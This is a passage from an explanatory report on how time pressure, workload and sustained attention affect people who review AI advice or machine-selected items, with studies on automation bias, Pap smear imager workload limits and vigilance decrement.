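| Unhurried (a = 1.5) | 5% | 2% | 13% |
| Hurried (a = 0.75) | 18% | 3% | 59% |

When she hurries, wrong advice misleads her more than four times as often, because a head start of 0.5 covers two-thirds of the distance to the lower boundary but only a third of the distance to the higher one. She also gains more from correct advice when she hurries. If the machine is right 80% of the time, advice reduces her overall error rate from 18.2% to 14.4% when she is hurried and from 4.7% to 3.9% when she is not.

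With this head start, advice improves her decisions only if the machine is right more than 73% of the time, whether or not she is in a hurry. If the machine were right 60% of the time, her error rate when hurried would rise to about 25%. The head start is an assumption made for illustration, but it explains how time pressure can lead people to accept more wrong advice and still benefit more from the advice overall.

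### AI advice under time pressure

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether more time helps people reject wrong advice. They recruited 47 people online to predict whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and weekly study time. After 15 practice cases, participants judged 36 more while shown an AI prediction. Each case lasted 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and participants could not move on early.

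The researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate. In eight of the cases, they reversed a correct prediction to see who would notice. Participants rejected these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The trend was statistically significant, but the estimate was imprecise, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 27 percentage points for the gain from the 15 extra seconds. In the other cases, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The extra time therefore seems to have helped them where they had reason to doubt the AI, without making them more likely to disagree with it in general.

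People who accept wrong advice more often would not necessarily do better without the advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of logical rules. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. An AI that would have scored 0.70 by itself gave advice either alongside the question or after the participant's first answer. Some participants saw timers with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, but they could take longer.

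The main results come from an experiment with 316 people, each of whom worked either with timers or without them for 20 minutes:

| | Score without timers | Score with timers | Seconds per puzzle without timers | Seconds per puzzle with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 |
| AI advice with the question | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 |
| AI advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 |

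Among people who saw the advice with the question, time pressure increased agreement with bad advice (including advice that was correct but inferior) from 41% to 59%. Even so, they scored 0.74 under pressure, while people working unaided scored 0.51. The advice raised scores by 0.11 points a puzzle without timers and 0.23 with them. Accepting it quickly was a reasonable policy on average, because the AI was usually right and the puzzles were hard to solve in 45 seconds.

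When people under time pressure had to give a first answer before seeing the advice, their agreement with bad advice fell to 44%, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and had similar scores. Some people benefited much more than others. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues looked at the half of participants who most often followed bad advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these people were right about 55% of the time when they saw the advice at once and 70% when they answered first.

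An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, gave less clear results. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Unaided scores were about the same in both, and the increase in agreement with bad advice wasn't statistically significant. Participants who had worked with a timer kept up their faster pace after it was removed, which may have hidden the effect. This carryover also suggests that brief time pressure can change how people work afterward.

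AI can also save time without a measurable loss of accuracy. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, AI help cut the median reading time from 6 seconds a case to 3, and diagnostic accuracy didn't change significantly. One reader's median fell from 9 seconds to 3, while two others hardly changed speed. In the drift-diffusion model, good advice may make evidence accumulate faster as well as giving one answer a head start. If v doubles, the screener can halve her boundary from 1.5 to 0.75 and still get only 5% of bags wrong, in a quarter of the time.

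### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

The participants in the student and alien experiments were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, a routine task on which they often disagree. Two weeks later, they repeated the estimates with an AI prediction on the screen. In both rounds, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

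Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With AI help, their average errors were 11.7 and 12.2 points. The AI improved their estimates overall. It may also have reduced the effect of the time pressure, but the difference between the two increases in error wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. They counted a case as automation bias when an expert's estimate was on the correct side without AI but moved to the wrong side with a wrong AI prediction. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates (about 7%), as often with the countdown as without it (19 cases each). In 29 estimates, correct AI advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. The AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average,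 but experts who crossed the threshold to agree with it were wrong more often than right.

Some of those 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who judges the same difficult image two weeks later may give a different answer by chance, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

Time pressure did move experts further towards the AI's estimate. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The score fell by 0.06 with each step up the four bands of experience, about as much as the countdown raised it.

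Rosbach and colleagues also report that automation bias became more severe under time pressure. They base this on the 19 wrong estimates made with the countdown, which were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 for the 19 made without it. Those errors varied so much that chance could easily explain the gap. The shift towards the AI's estimate is the stronger finding, but it doesn't by itself imply that more decisions were wrong. They also note that pathologists normally feel time pressure from the number of cases waiting rather than from a clock on each image, and may behave differently under that kind of pressure.

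### When the advice arrives

Studies disagree on whether time pressure makes people rely more on a machine. Rosbach and colleagues note that Rice and colleagues (2008) found more reliance under time constraints, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found less. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people made a first judgment, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds. Shortening the first stage had no consistent effect on reliance, but shortening the second usually reduced it.

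Whether the AI answers before or after the person could explain much of this disagreement. It is easiest for a hurried person to accept the AI's answer if it comes first, and to keep her own if she has already given one. Answering first therefore protects her from bad advice but also makes her more likely to ignore good advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) summarises earlier research in which delaying the recommendation, or requiring a provisional decision first, made people less likely to accept it, whether or not it was accurate.

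*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared early and delayed AI advice in a much faster task. Seventeen people watched a simulated drone flight in virtual reality and classified objects on the ground as targets or non-targets. They had 2.5 seconds to answer. When the AI was right, participants were correct 87% of the time with early advice and 90% with delayed advice. When it was wrong, they were correct 50% of the time with early advice and 61% with delayed advice.

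Baker and colleagues overstate the result when they attribute the lower figure to "blind compliance". With only two possible answers, people who always followed a wrong suggestion would have scored zero, but participants resisted about half the time. The fast assistant was also less accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of early advice from the effect of how reliable each assistant seemed.

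The experiment also raises a problem for organisations that add reviewers to catch errors. Baker and colleagues combined the recorded answers into simulated teams of eight. When the slow assistant was wrong, the teams reached the correct answer every time. When the fast assistant was wrong, they did so only 74% of the time, because the same suggestion had misled several members at once. These people never worked together, and real colleagues might talk each other out of a mistake. But a second reviewer provides less independent protection if they see the same machine recommendation as the first.

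### Longer judgments

An experiment by Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, comes closer to the kind of review that the drift-diffusion model can't describe. They gave 393 people a set of documents about a contaminated town, including a newspaper article, a campaign pamphlet and a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to reach a decision and defend it in an essay. Some could use a chatbot that had access to the documents, either for the first third of the time, the last third or throughout. The essay score depended mainly on how many valid arguments participants made:

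| Access to the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start scored highest when they had 10 minutes and lowest when they had 30. The chatbot's effect depended on the time available, and this overall pattern was statistically significant, but the individual comparisons are less certain. Early access produced significantly better essays than late access in the 10-minute group, but people with early access did not differ significantly from people without the chatbot at either time limit.

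The results suggest that extra time helps people less when they begin with a machine's account of the evidence. The additional 20 minutes raised the average score by 3.01 points among people without the chatbot and by 1.22 among those who had it throughout. In the 30-minute group, people who had it throughout also remembered significantly less of the documents than those without it. A reviewer who reads an AI summary first may therefore not benefit from a longer deadline unless she uses the time to read the material herself.

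### Contested reports of twenty-second checks

Press reports from the war in Gaza describe very short human checks of machine-generated military targets, but they rest on contested testimony. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an account of Lavender, an Israeli military system that scored people in Gaza on how closely they matched the characteristics of militants. According to The Washington Times (2024), the account relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. Fortune (2024) reports the officers' claims that the list reached as many as 37,000 people and that they mostly just confirmed the target was a man, but says it couldn't verify their accounts. The Israeli military disputes this description, and in a reply quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) it called Lavender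 a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The Conversation quotes a further statement that analysts must examine each target independently. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* repeats the 20-second claim, also based on officers who spoke to the magazine. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and fatigue could explain such hurried checks. The commentary interprets the testimony and doesn't independently confirm how long the checks took or how many errors they missed.

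## Computer-guided Pap smear reading

Evidence on hurried checks is firmer for Pap smears, because researchers have timed technologists at different speeds and had colleagues reread their slides. A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory worker who specialises in examining cells, searches it under a microscope for cancer and for changes that could lead to it, then grades any findings. High-grade lesions are the most likely to become cancer, low-grade lesions are less worrying, and "atypical" cells look unusual but may be harmless.

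The ThinPrep Imaging System does part of the searching for the cytotechnologist. According to its label, Hologic's *Operation Summary and Clinical Information*, a computer first scans the slide, measures features such as the darkness of the cell nuclei, and records the positions of 22 small areas, or fields of view, for her to examine. A motorised microscope then moves from field to field as she presses a key. If she sees nothing abnormal in them, she can sign the slide out as negative. Otherwise she has to review the whole slide, which has about 120 fields.

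The imager doesn't limit how long the cytotechnologist looks at a field. The pressure to hurry comes from the number of slides her laboratory expects in a day, so she is paced by quota. The two-stage review also makes it risky to rush the first look, because if she dismisses an abnormal cell in the 22 fields the imager selects, she may never look at the rest of the slide.

### From 100 slides a day to 200

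The United States limited technologists' workloads before laboratories had the imager. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, traces the limit to a 1987 newspaper report about "Pap mills" that gave screeners an incentive to rush. A 1988 federal law led to a maximum of 100 slides in an eight-hour day, or 4.8 minutes per slide.

The imager's original 2002 label doubled the slide limit to 200, according to the copy held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Those slides had to be read over at least eight hours, and at most 100 of them could receive a full manual review.

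The evidence came from a trial with eight technologists at four laboratories. They read slides from 9,550 women by hand and then, 48 days later, with the imager. The share of abnormal slides they detected rose from 75.6% to 82.0%. For high-grade lesions and cancer, it rose from 74.1% to 79.9%, but there were only 139 such slides and the increase wasn't statistically significant. The technologists also worked faster, with the laboratories averaging 68 to 80 slides per eight-hour day by hand and 109 to 204 with the imager.

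The trial's analysts calculated the fastest laboratory's figure of 204 slides a day by scaling its technologists' hourly rate up to eight hours, but the technologists used the imager for about 4.5 hours a day. The fastest technologist's average of 230 represents about 121 slides in 4.2 hours. The highest figure in the trial, 320, was the hourly rate from her fastest day multiplied by eight.

*Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*, by the FDA scientist Faison (2012), describes how screening rates were turned into a daily workload limit. The analysts excluded days with less than four hours of screening and data from any technologist whose accuracy had fallen. They then took a rate between the 85th and 90th percentiles and multiplied it by eight hours, without allowing for breaks. The limit is therefore based on a speed that fast, accurate technologists reached for part of a day.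 Faison accepts it as an upper limit but not as an everyday workload.

The trial provided some evidence that fast reading was safe. With the imager, detection of high-grade lesions rose by 13.6 percentage points at the fastest laboratory and fell by 2.5 points at the slowest. But the fastest laboratory had only 22 slides with high-grade lesions or cancer, and its technologists may have been unusually skilled.

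### The FDA's counting rule

The limit of 200 also assumed that most slides wouldn't need a full review. In the trial, 22% did, or 44 slides in every 200. If a full review takes 4.8 minutes and the 22 fields take f minutes, a technologist who reads 200 slides in eight hours (480 minutes) has:

200f + 44 × 4.8 = 480

This makes f about 1.35 minutes, so a slide that needs both stages takes about 6.15 minutes. If half of a laboratory's slides needed both stages, 200 slides would take 12.5 hours. The old label still allowed 200 in eight hours, because it counted every slide once.

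In July 2010, the FDA told laboratories to count differently:

| What the technologist reviews | Counts as |
|---|---|
| The selected fields only | 0.5 |
| The whole slide only | 1 |
| The selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 |

The total can't exceed 100 in a day of at least eight hours. A technologist who reviews only the selected fields on 80 slides and does both stages on another 40 reaches that limit after 120 slides, because the first group counts as 40 and the second as 60.

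Weights based on the trial's times would have been about 0.28 and 1.28, but Faison presents 0.5 and 1.5 as simpler and safer. If a share m of a screener's slides needs both stages, she can handle at most 100/(0.5 + m) slides. At the trial's rate of 22%, the limit is 139 slides instead of 200.

The rule also gives the screener a reason to do fewer full reviews. She can handle 143 slides if she fully reviews 20% of them and 182 if she fully reviews 5%, even if some of the slides she passes needed a closer look. The FDA warned laboratories never to use the maximum as a performance target. It also complained that supervisors weren't setting the individual limits that the law requires.

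### Three technologists at three speeds

In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) tested what happens when the same people read slides faster. Three technologists in Indianapolis, with 2.5, 7.5 and 18.5 years' experience, read 9,667 slides over eight weeks. They had no other duties and skipped their usual check of patient details, which takes about a minute per slide.

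For three weeks they worked at their usual speed, and for the next three they went as fast as they felt was safe. In the last two weeks, the researchers asked each of them to aim for about 15% more slides than in the second phase, but didn't make this compulsory. Other technologists reread every slide. The published results for the first and last phases were:

| | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
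| Slides a day, each counted as 1 | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides with a full review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Slides reported as atypical | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Slides reported as high-grade | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Missed cases found on rereading | 11 | 21 |

By the FDA's count, the technologists' workload rose from about 66 slides a day to 83, both within the legal limit of 100. A technologist who worked at that limit and fully reviewed 20% of her slides would have about 3.4 minutes per slide, less than these technologists had in their fastest phase.

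The lower detection rate fits the speed–accuracy trade-off, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the published numbers are inconsistent. The paper reports 300 abnormal slides out of 3,107 in the last phase, which is 9.7%, not 8.3%. The counts for the three technologists add up to 267, or 8.6%. In a simple test, the fall from 10.4% is statistically significant with the lower count (p is about 0.02) but not with the higher one (p is about 0.3). Both results are weaker evidence of a fall than the paper's reported p-value of less than 0.001.

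Missed cases rose from 3.8% to 7.0% of abnormal findings (p = 0.08). Elsheikh and colleagues also calculated a p-value below 0.01 by tripling the number of missed cases, because an earlier study had estimated that rereading finds only 30% of them. But this calculation counts 64 estimated cases as if they had been observed.

In interviews, the three technologists said they had saved time by no longer glancing outside the edges of the selected fields and by ignoring subtle signs that would normally prompt a full review. They also stopped discussing difficult slides with colleagues because it took too long. Two used timers. The technologists set themselves quotas, although the researchers hadn't set any. They felt guilty that they were thinking less about patients, and all three said they couldn't routinely work at the two faster speeds.

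The slide readers' accounts suggest that they needed stronger evidence to call a slide abnormal when working faster. Tests for HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancers, support this. Among the slides they reported as atypical, the share with a positive HPV test rose from 47.6% to 58.6%, so some of the reports they no longer made may have been false alarms. By the paper's counts, slides that were both atypical and HPV-positive made up about 3.2% of all slides at the usual speed and 3.3% in the fastest phase. But rereading also found more missed cases, mostly atypical cells and high-grade lesions, so the extra speed probably harmed detection.

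Elsheikh and colleagues argue that cutting full reviews caused much of the decline. The technologist who cut them least, by 12%, had the smallest fall in abnormal findings, at 6%. But the one who cut them most, by 25%, had a fall of 13%, smaller than the 27% fall for the technologist who cut them by 18%. Three people are too few to establish the pattern. All three also went from slow to fast, had only weeks to adapt, and knew that colleagues would reread their slides.

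A second study found a larger decline. Elsheikh describes how Levi and colleagues used the same design at another laboratory, with three technologists and a rival imager that selects ten fields. The technologists' workload rose from 76.7 slides a day to 114.1, and their time per slide fell from 5.5 minutes to 3.7. They fully reviewed 19% of slides, down from 38%, and reported 10.5% of slides as abnormal, down from 15.5%. Elsheikh also co-wrote this study, so it isn't an independent check, but it makes it less likely that one laboratory or one machine explains the result.

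Some evidence also comes from ordinary work. Lane (2011), in *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy*, summarises a study in which Elsheikh's group followed four technologists for eight months. Two of them read faster in the afternoon than in the morning and found significantly fewer abnormal slides. They could have found fewer because they read faster or because they were tired.

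### Where the imager stops helping

These studies followed a few people closely. Renshaw and Elsheikh (2011), in *Predicting screening sensitivity from workload in gynecologic cytology*, reviewed research from many laboratories instead. Elsheikh (2015) describes three ranges of workload that emerged when the reviewers compared the imager with manual reading:

| Slides a day, each counted as 1 | Finding |
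|---|---|
| Under 60 | Workload didn't affect accuracy |
| 60 to 103 | The imager consistently improved detection of high-grade lesions |
| Above 103 | The imager didn't improve detection of high-grade lesions |

A laboratory can therefore use the imager to find more high-grade lesions or to read many more slides, but perhaps not both. Elsheikh adds that when technologists reported more atypical cells, they reported fewer high-grade lesions. He suggests they were calling serious abnormalities "atypical" instead of classifying them precisely.

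These boundaries are approximate because the laboratories had different staff and patients, and the limit of 103 slides partly reflects which workloads researchers happened to study. Renshaw and Elsheikh found that the number of abnormal slides predicted detection better than the total number of slides. With the imager, detection of atypical and low-grade abnormalities began to fall at about seven abnormal slides a day. A technologist would reach that number after 70 slides if 10% were abnormal, or after 140 if 5% were. Renshaw and Elsheikh also warn that individual technologists probably vary widely.

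The imager's apparent benefit also depends on how fast people worked without it. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* reanalyses three large trials. Compared with all manual readers, automated help detected abnormal slides at 1.07 times the manual rate. The ratio fell to 0.81 when the comparison included only people who read by hand for less than six hours a day, read no more than 50 slides and spent at least six minutes on each. For high-grade lesions, the ratio was 1.40 at sites where people read ten or more slides an hour by hand and 0.97 at other sites. The reanalysis found no evidence that automated help detected more than unhurried technologists did.

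Imaging Technology News reports on a study of samples from 55,164 Australian women, in which technologists found 1.3 more high-grade abnormalities per 1,000 women when they used the imager, a statistically significant increase of 17%. This result is compatible with the case against very high workloads, since Renshaw and Elsheikh also found a benefit at moderate ones.

### An average of 70 slides

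In September 2011, the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory's technologists average no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's count. The review by Renshaw and Elsheikh also gives a figure of 70 slides a day, but they counted each slide as 1, so the two workloads differ. The next table shows the main workloads by both counts. The rows for the two limits, the society's average and the top of the middle range assume the rate of full reviews shown in brackets.

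| Workload | Slides handled | FDA count |
|---|---|---|
| Elsheikh and colleagues, usual speed | 88 | 66 |
| Society's recommended average (20%) | 100 | 70 |
| Top of the middle range (20%) | 103 | 72 |
| Elsheikh and colleagues, fastest phase | 118.5 | 83 |
| FDA limit since 2010 (20%) | 143 | 100 |
| Original limit (22%) | 200 | 144 |

The society also recommended a full review of at least 15% of slides, or twice the percentage that are abnormal if that is higher. Following this advice would keep technologists from skipping full reviews to fit in more slides. The society advised limiting screening to seven hours of an eight-hour shift, with two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch away from the microscope.

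The figure was lower partly because the trials had not counted all the time a slide takes. Elsheikh, who chaired the society's task force, allows 48 seconds to handle and align each slide and 43 seconds for computer records. A technologist who reads 200 slides in eight hours has 144 seconds for each, which leaves 53 seconds for the 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds a field. At 100 slides, she has about nine seconds a field. The task force also rejected limits calculated by extending a few hours' work to a full day, citing evidence that most technologists perform worse after four hours.

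Seventy is a maximum for the laboratory's average, because people differ and some slides take longer than others. The direct evidence for it is modest, consisting of two studies of three people each and comparisons between laboratories. Elsheikh and Renshaw also sat on the task force that evaluated their own research. But many laboratories wouldn't have had to change much to follow the recommendation. Elsheikh cites a survey in which few large commercial laboratories took part. All the hospital laboratories in it averaged 100 slides a day or fewer, counting each slide as 1, and 88% of the others averaged no more than 120.

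In *Automated Cytology Workload*, Gill (2012), an independent consultant, told a federal advisory committee that almost any lower workload limit would be an improvement, but that changing the limit alone wouldn't be enough. Roberson (2012) asked for more accurate records of screening hours and of the time technologists spend on data entry and breaks.

### Limits in 2026 and newer AI systems

The society's average is still only advice. The imager's 2021 label uses the FDA's count and maximum of 100, but the label's conclusions still give the old limit of 200. Supervisors must also set a limit for each technologist based on her performance and reassess it every six months (Gagnon, 2012). The federal rule requires technologists to record how many slides they examine and how many hours they spend on them, according to CustomsMobile's copy, *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities*, checked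 in February 2026.

The maximum falls in proportion when a technologist screens for less than eight hours. New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), a set of proposed revisions from August, counts only the time she spends examining slides. Under the label's formula, a technologist who spends six hours of her shift at the microscope could screen up to 75 slides, as the FDA counts them.

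Other countries have set lower limits. PathologyOutlines lists daily maximums of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 25 to 50 in Italy and 32 in the United Kingdom. Differences in how each country counts slides could make the gaps look larger or smaller than they are.

Newer systems replace the microscope with a screen. According to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN210035*, the FDA authorised Hologic's Genius system in January 2024. Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm* describes an AI algorithm that picks out suspicious objects from a digital image of the slide and displays them as a gallery. The technologist can also open the image of the whole slide, and if she is still unsure, she examines the glass slide under a microscope. The AI doesn't sign out slides without her.

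The half-slide count has carried over to this system. On its product page, *Genius® Digital Diagnostics System*, Hologic counts an AI-guided review as 0.5 and claims that it takes about 50% less time per case. At that weight, a technologist who never had to look beyond the gallery could review 200 cases a day within a limit of 100. In its instructions, Hologic (2024) still tells supervisors to set individual limits.

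A well-designed gallery might save time without making technologists less careful, because they no longer have to move from field to field. Innolitics describes a study of 1,994 slides that compared the system with manual reading and the older imager. To find a safe daily workload, researchers would also need to test the same technologists on the gallery at several speeds, preferably in varying order and with more than three people.

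## How attention declines during long monitoring

The two technologists who found fewer abnormal slides in the afternoon may have been reading too fast or getting tired. In experiments published in 1948, Norman Mackworth kept the pace constant so that only the time on task changed. He was working for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines.

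Radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched a screen for small blips. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they were well trained and clearly motivated, but they missed more blips as a patrol went on. Mackworth imitated the radar screen with a pointer that moved in regular steps over a plain white background, like a clock hand. Observers had to report when it occasionally made a double jump. Over a two-hour watch, detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly.

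*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of this research, reproduces similar curves from three laboratories. In each, about 30 targets appeared an hour. The National Academies chapter cites a review of many such tasks, in which the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes and at least half of it came in the first 15. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) notes that these smooth curves are averages, which individual observers rarely follow closely.

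Mackworth also found that the decline could be reduced or prevented by a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or telling observers how well they were doing. Urging them to pay special attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which people who had received feedback on their performance during training still did better in a later session without it.

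### Why the number of harmless items matters

The event rate is the number of items, faulty or not, that appear per unit of time. Most items need no response, but the National Academies chapter reports that when the event rate is high, people detect targets more slowly and less often, and their performance usually declines more steeply during the watch.

Performance could be worse at faster rates partly because a smaller share of the items are targets. If a screener sees 30 prohibited items an hour, one bag in ten contains such an item at 5 bags a minute, but only one in 60 does at 30 bags a minute, so she has less reason to suspect any particular bag. Several researchers removed this difference by increasing the number of targets in step with the number of harmless items, and performance was still worse at the faster rate.

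A slower rate also leaves more time to rest. An observer who knows the rhythm can relax for most of the 12 seconds between events at 5 events a minute, but has only two seconds between them at 30 a minute. When Mark Scerbo and colleagues presented events at irregular times, observers had to watch continuously, and their performance fell. A machine that releases items at irregular intervals can therefore require more continuous attention than one that releases them regularly at the same average rate.

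People can miss more targets as monitoring continues when those targets are rare. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* describes an experiment with 110-second blocks of trials. When a block contained 16 targets, participants improved with practice, missing 29% at first and about 17% later on. When it contained only two, misses rose from 40% in the first block to 76% in the last. These last figures are imprecise because each person had only two targets per block, but the two conditions clearly moved in opposite directions.

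Expectations formed under one condition also carry over to the next. The National Academies chapter cites several studies in which observers who trained with frequent targets did better in later tests than those who trained with rare ones, whether the test targets were frequent or rare.

### Parasuraman's experiment on pace and memory

By the 1970s, researchers disagreed about whether observers lost sensitivity during a watch or only became more reluctant to report a target. In experiments by Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory, people watched a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and looked for slightly brighter flashes. Their d′, a measure of sensitivity, didn't fall. Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that d′ fell consistently when people watched a steadily moving clock hand and looked for brief pauses. Mackworth later ran the flash task at two speeds, and d′ fell at the fast rate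 but not at the slow one.

Raja Parasuraman thought memory mattered as well as speed. In what he called a simultaneous task, an item contains everything the observer needs to judge it. In a successive task, the observer has to compare the item with a remembered standard. Proofreading is a simultaneous task when the original text is beside the copy, and a successive task when the proofreader has to remember the original.

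Parasuraman's 1979 experiment, as Klein and Feltmate describe it, used sounds. In the simultaneous task, each event was a short burst of noise, and the target was a burst with a tone in it. In the successive task, each event was a tone, and the target was a slightly louder one, which people could recognise only by remembering the usual loudness. Separate groups did each task at 15 or 30 sounds a minute, for three periods of 15 minutes. About one sound in 15 was a target at both speeds. After every sound, participants chose one of four answers that showed how confident they were, so Parasuraman could use their confidence as well as their yes-or-no judgments to estimate d′.

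Hits and false alarms both fell over time in all four groups, so listeners seem to have become more cautious. But sensitivity (d′) fell only in the group that had to remember the standard and heard 30 sounds a minute, double the slower pace. It did not fall at the faster pace when each sound contained all the evidence, or at the slower pace when listeners had to remember the standard.

The two tasks also differed in that only the simultaneous one involved picking a signal out of noise. Parasuraman ran a second experiment to check whether this explained the result. People watched a pair of flashing lights with no noise. When the target was a slight dimming of both lights, they had to compare the flash with earlier ones, and their d′ fell. When only one of the lights dimmed, or a small circle appeared inside one, they could see the difference in a single flash, and d′ held steady although hits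 declined.

Parasuraman and Roy Davies had pointed to the same combination in a review of earlier studies, with the dividing line at one event every 2.5 seconds, or 24 a minute. Most of the review work described so far is slower. Airport officers who spend an average of 7 seconds on a bag see fewer than nine a minute, and a programmer may spend many minutes on one pull request. A technologist at the old limit of 200 slides a day works close to the dividing line, with about 2.4 seconds for each field of view, and she also has to remember what normal cells look like. But she decides when to move on, whereas Parasuraman's participants could not control when the next sound came.

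Later research has cast doubt on the role of memory. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements in the Magnitude of the Vigilance Decrement* describes an experiment that matched the visual demands of simultaneous and successive tasks and adjusted display times to make them equally hard. Performance declined by the same amount in both. Some of the earlier difference may therefore be due to the successive tasks being harder or taking longer, not to their reliance on memory.

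### What the 1995 meta-analysis found

See and colleagues tested Parasuraman's idea in 1995 on a much larger body of evidence, 42 studies from 1980 to 1992 with 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they calculated an effect size by dividing the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of a watch by a measure of the unexplained variation in people's scores over time. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, and the average effect size was 0.71. This figure can't be converted directly into a number of missed targets.

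They also separated sensory tasks, in which the target is a physical change such as a brighter light, from cognitive tasks, which use letters, numbers or other symbols. In one cognitive task, people watched a series of blurred digits for a zero. The next table rearranges the averages that Klein and Feltmate reprint, with the number of conditions in brackets:

| Kind of task | Effect with slow events | Effect with fast events |
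|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, sensory | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Simultaneous, cognitive | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Successive, sensory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Successive, cognitive | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

(The rows add up to 136 conditions rather than 138, and their weighted average is 0.64, so the reprinted table doesn't quite reproduce the overall result.)

In two of the four kinds of task, sensitivity fell more when events came faster. The evidence is strongest for successive sensory tasks, the kind in Parasuraman's experiment, where the average effect was nearly twice as large with faster events in a comparison of 60 conditions. The increase for simultaneous cognitive tasks depends on a single slow condition. In the other two kinds, sensitivity fell slightly less when events came faster, though one of those comparisons has only eight conditions.

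See and colleagues also ran a regression that used the actual event rate in each condition instead of dividing conditions into slow and fast. The predicted effect rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest for successive sensory tasks, and from near zero to about 0.5 for simultaneous cognitive tasks. It declined modestly for simultaneous sensory and successive cognitive tasks.

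These results contradict Parasuraman's rule that only fast, memory-demanding tasks reduce sensitivity, since the largest average decline in the table was in slow tasks that needed no memory. A faster machine therefore may not always wear down a reviewer's ability to tell good items from bad. But the meta-analysis compared conditions from different laboratories, which differed in more than pace. Parasuraman changed only the speed and kept the sounds and the share of targets the same, so his experiment is better evidence of the effect of speed, at least in those tasks.

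### Caution, lost sensitivity or lapses

The meta-analysis depends on whether the original studies measured sensitivity correctly. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many recent studies could not have measured it correctly, because their participants hardly ever raised false alarms. An observer who grows more cautious normally makes fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits. If she made almost no false alarms to begin with, only her hits can fall noticeably, so her caution looks like lost sensitivity.

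A worked example shows the problem. Suppose an observer's true d′ is 4 throughout a watch, but she raises her cut-off from 3.0 to 3.5 standard deviations above the average harmless item. The researchers test her on 100 harmless items in each half. She will most likely raise no false alarms in either, and the formula for d′ can't use a rate of zero. A common solution is to count half a false alarm, or 0.5%:

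| | Cut-off | Hits | False alarms | True d′ | Estimated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 3.0 | 84% | 0 in 100 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Second half | 3.5 | 69% | 0 in 100 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The researchers would report that she had lost sensitivity, although she could tell the items apart as well as before.

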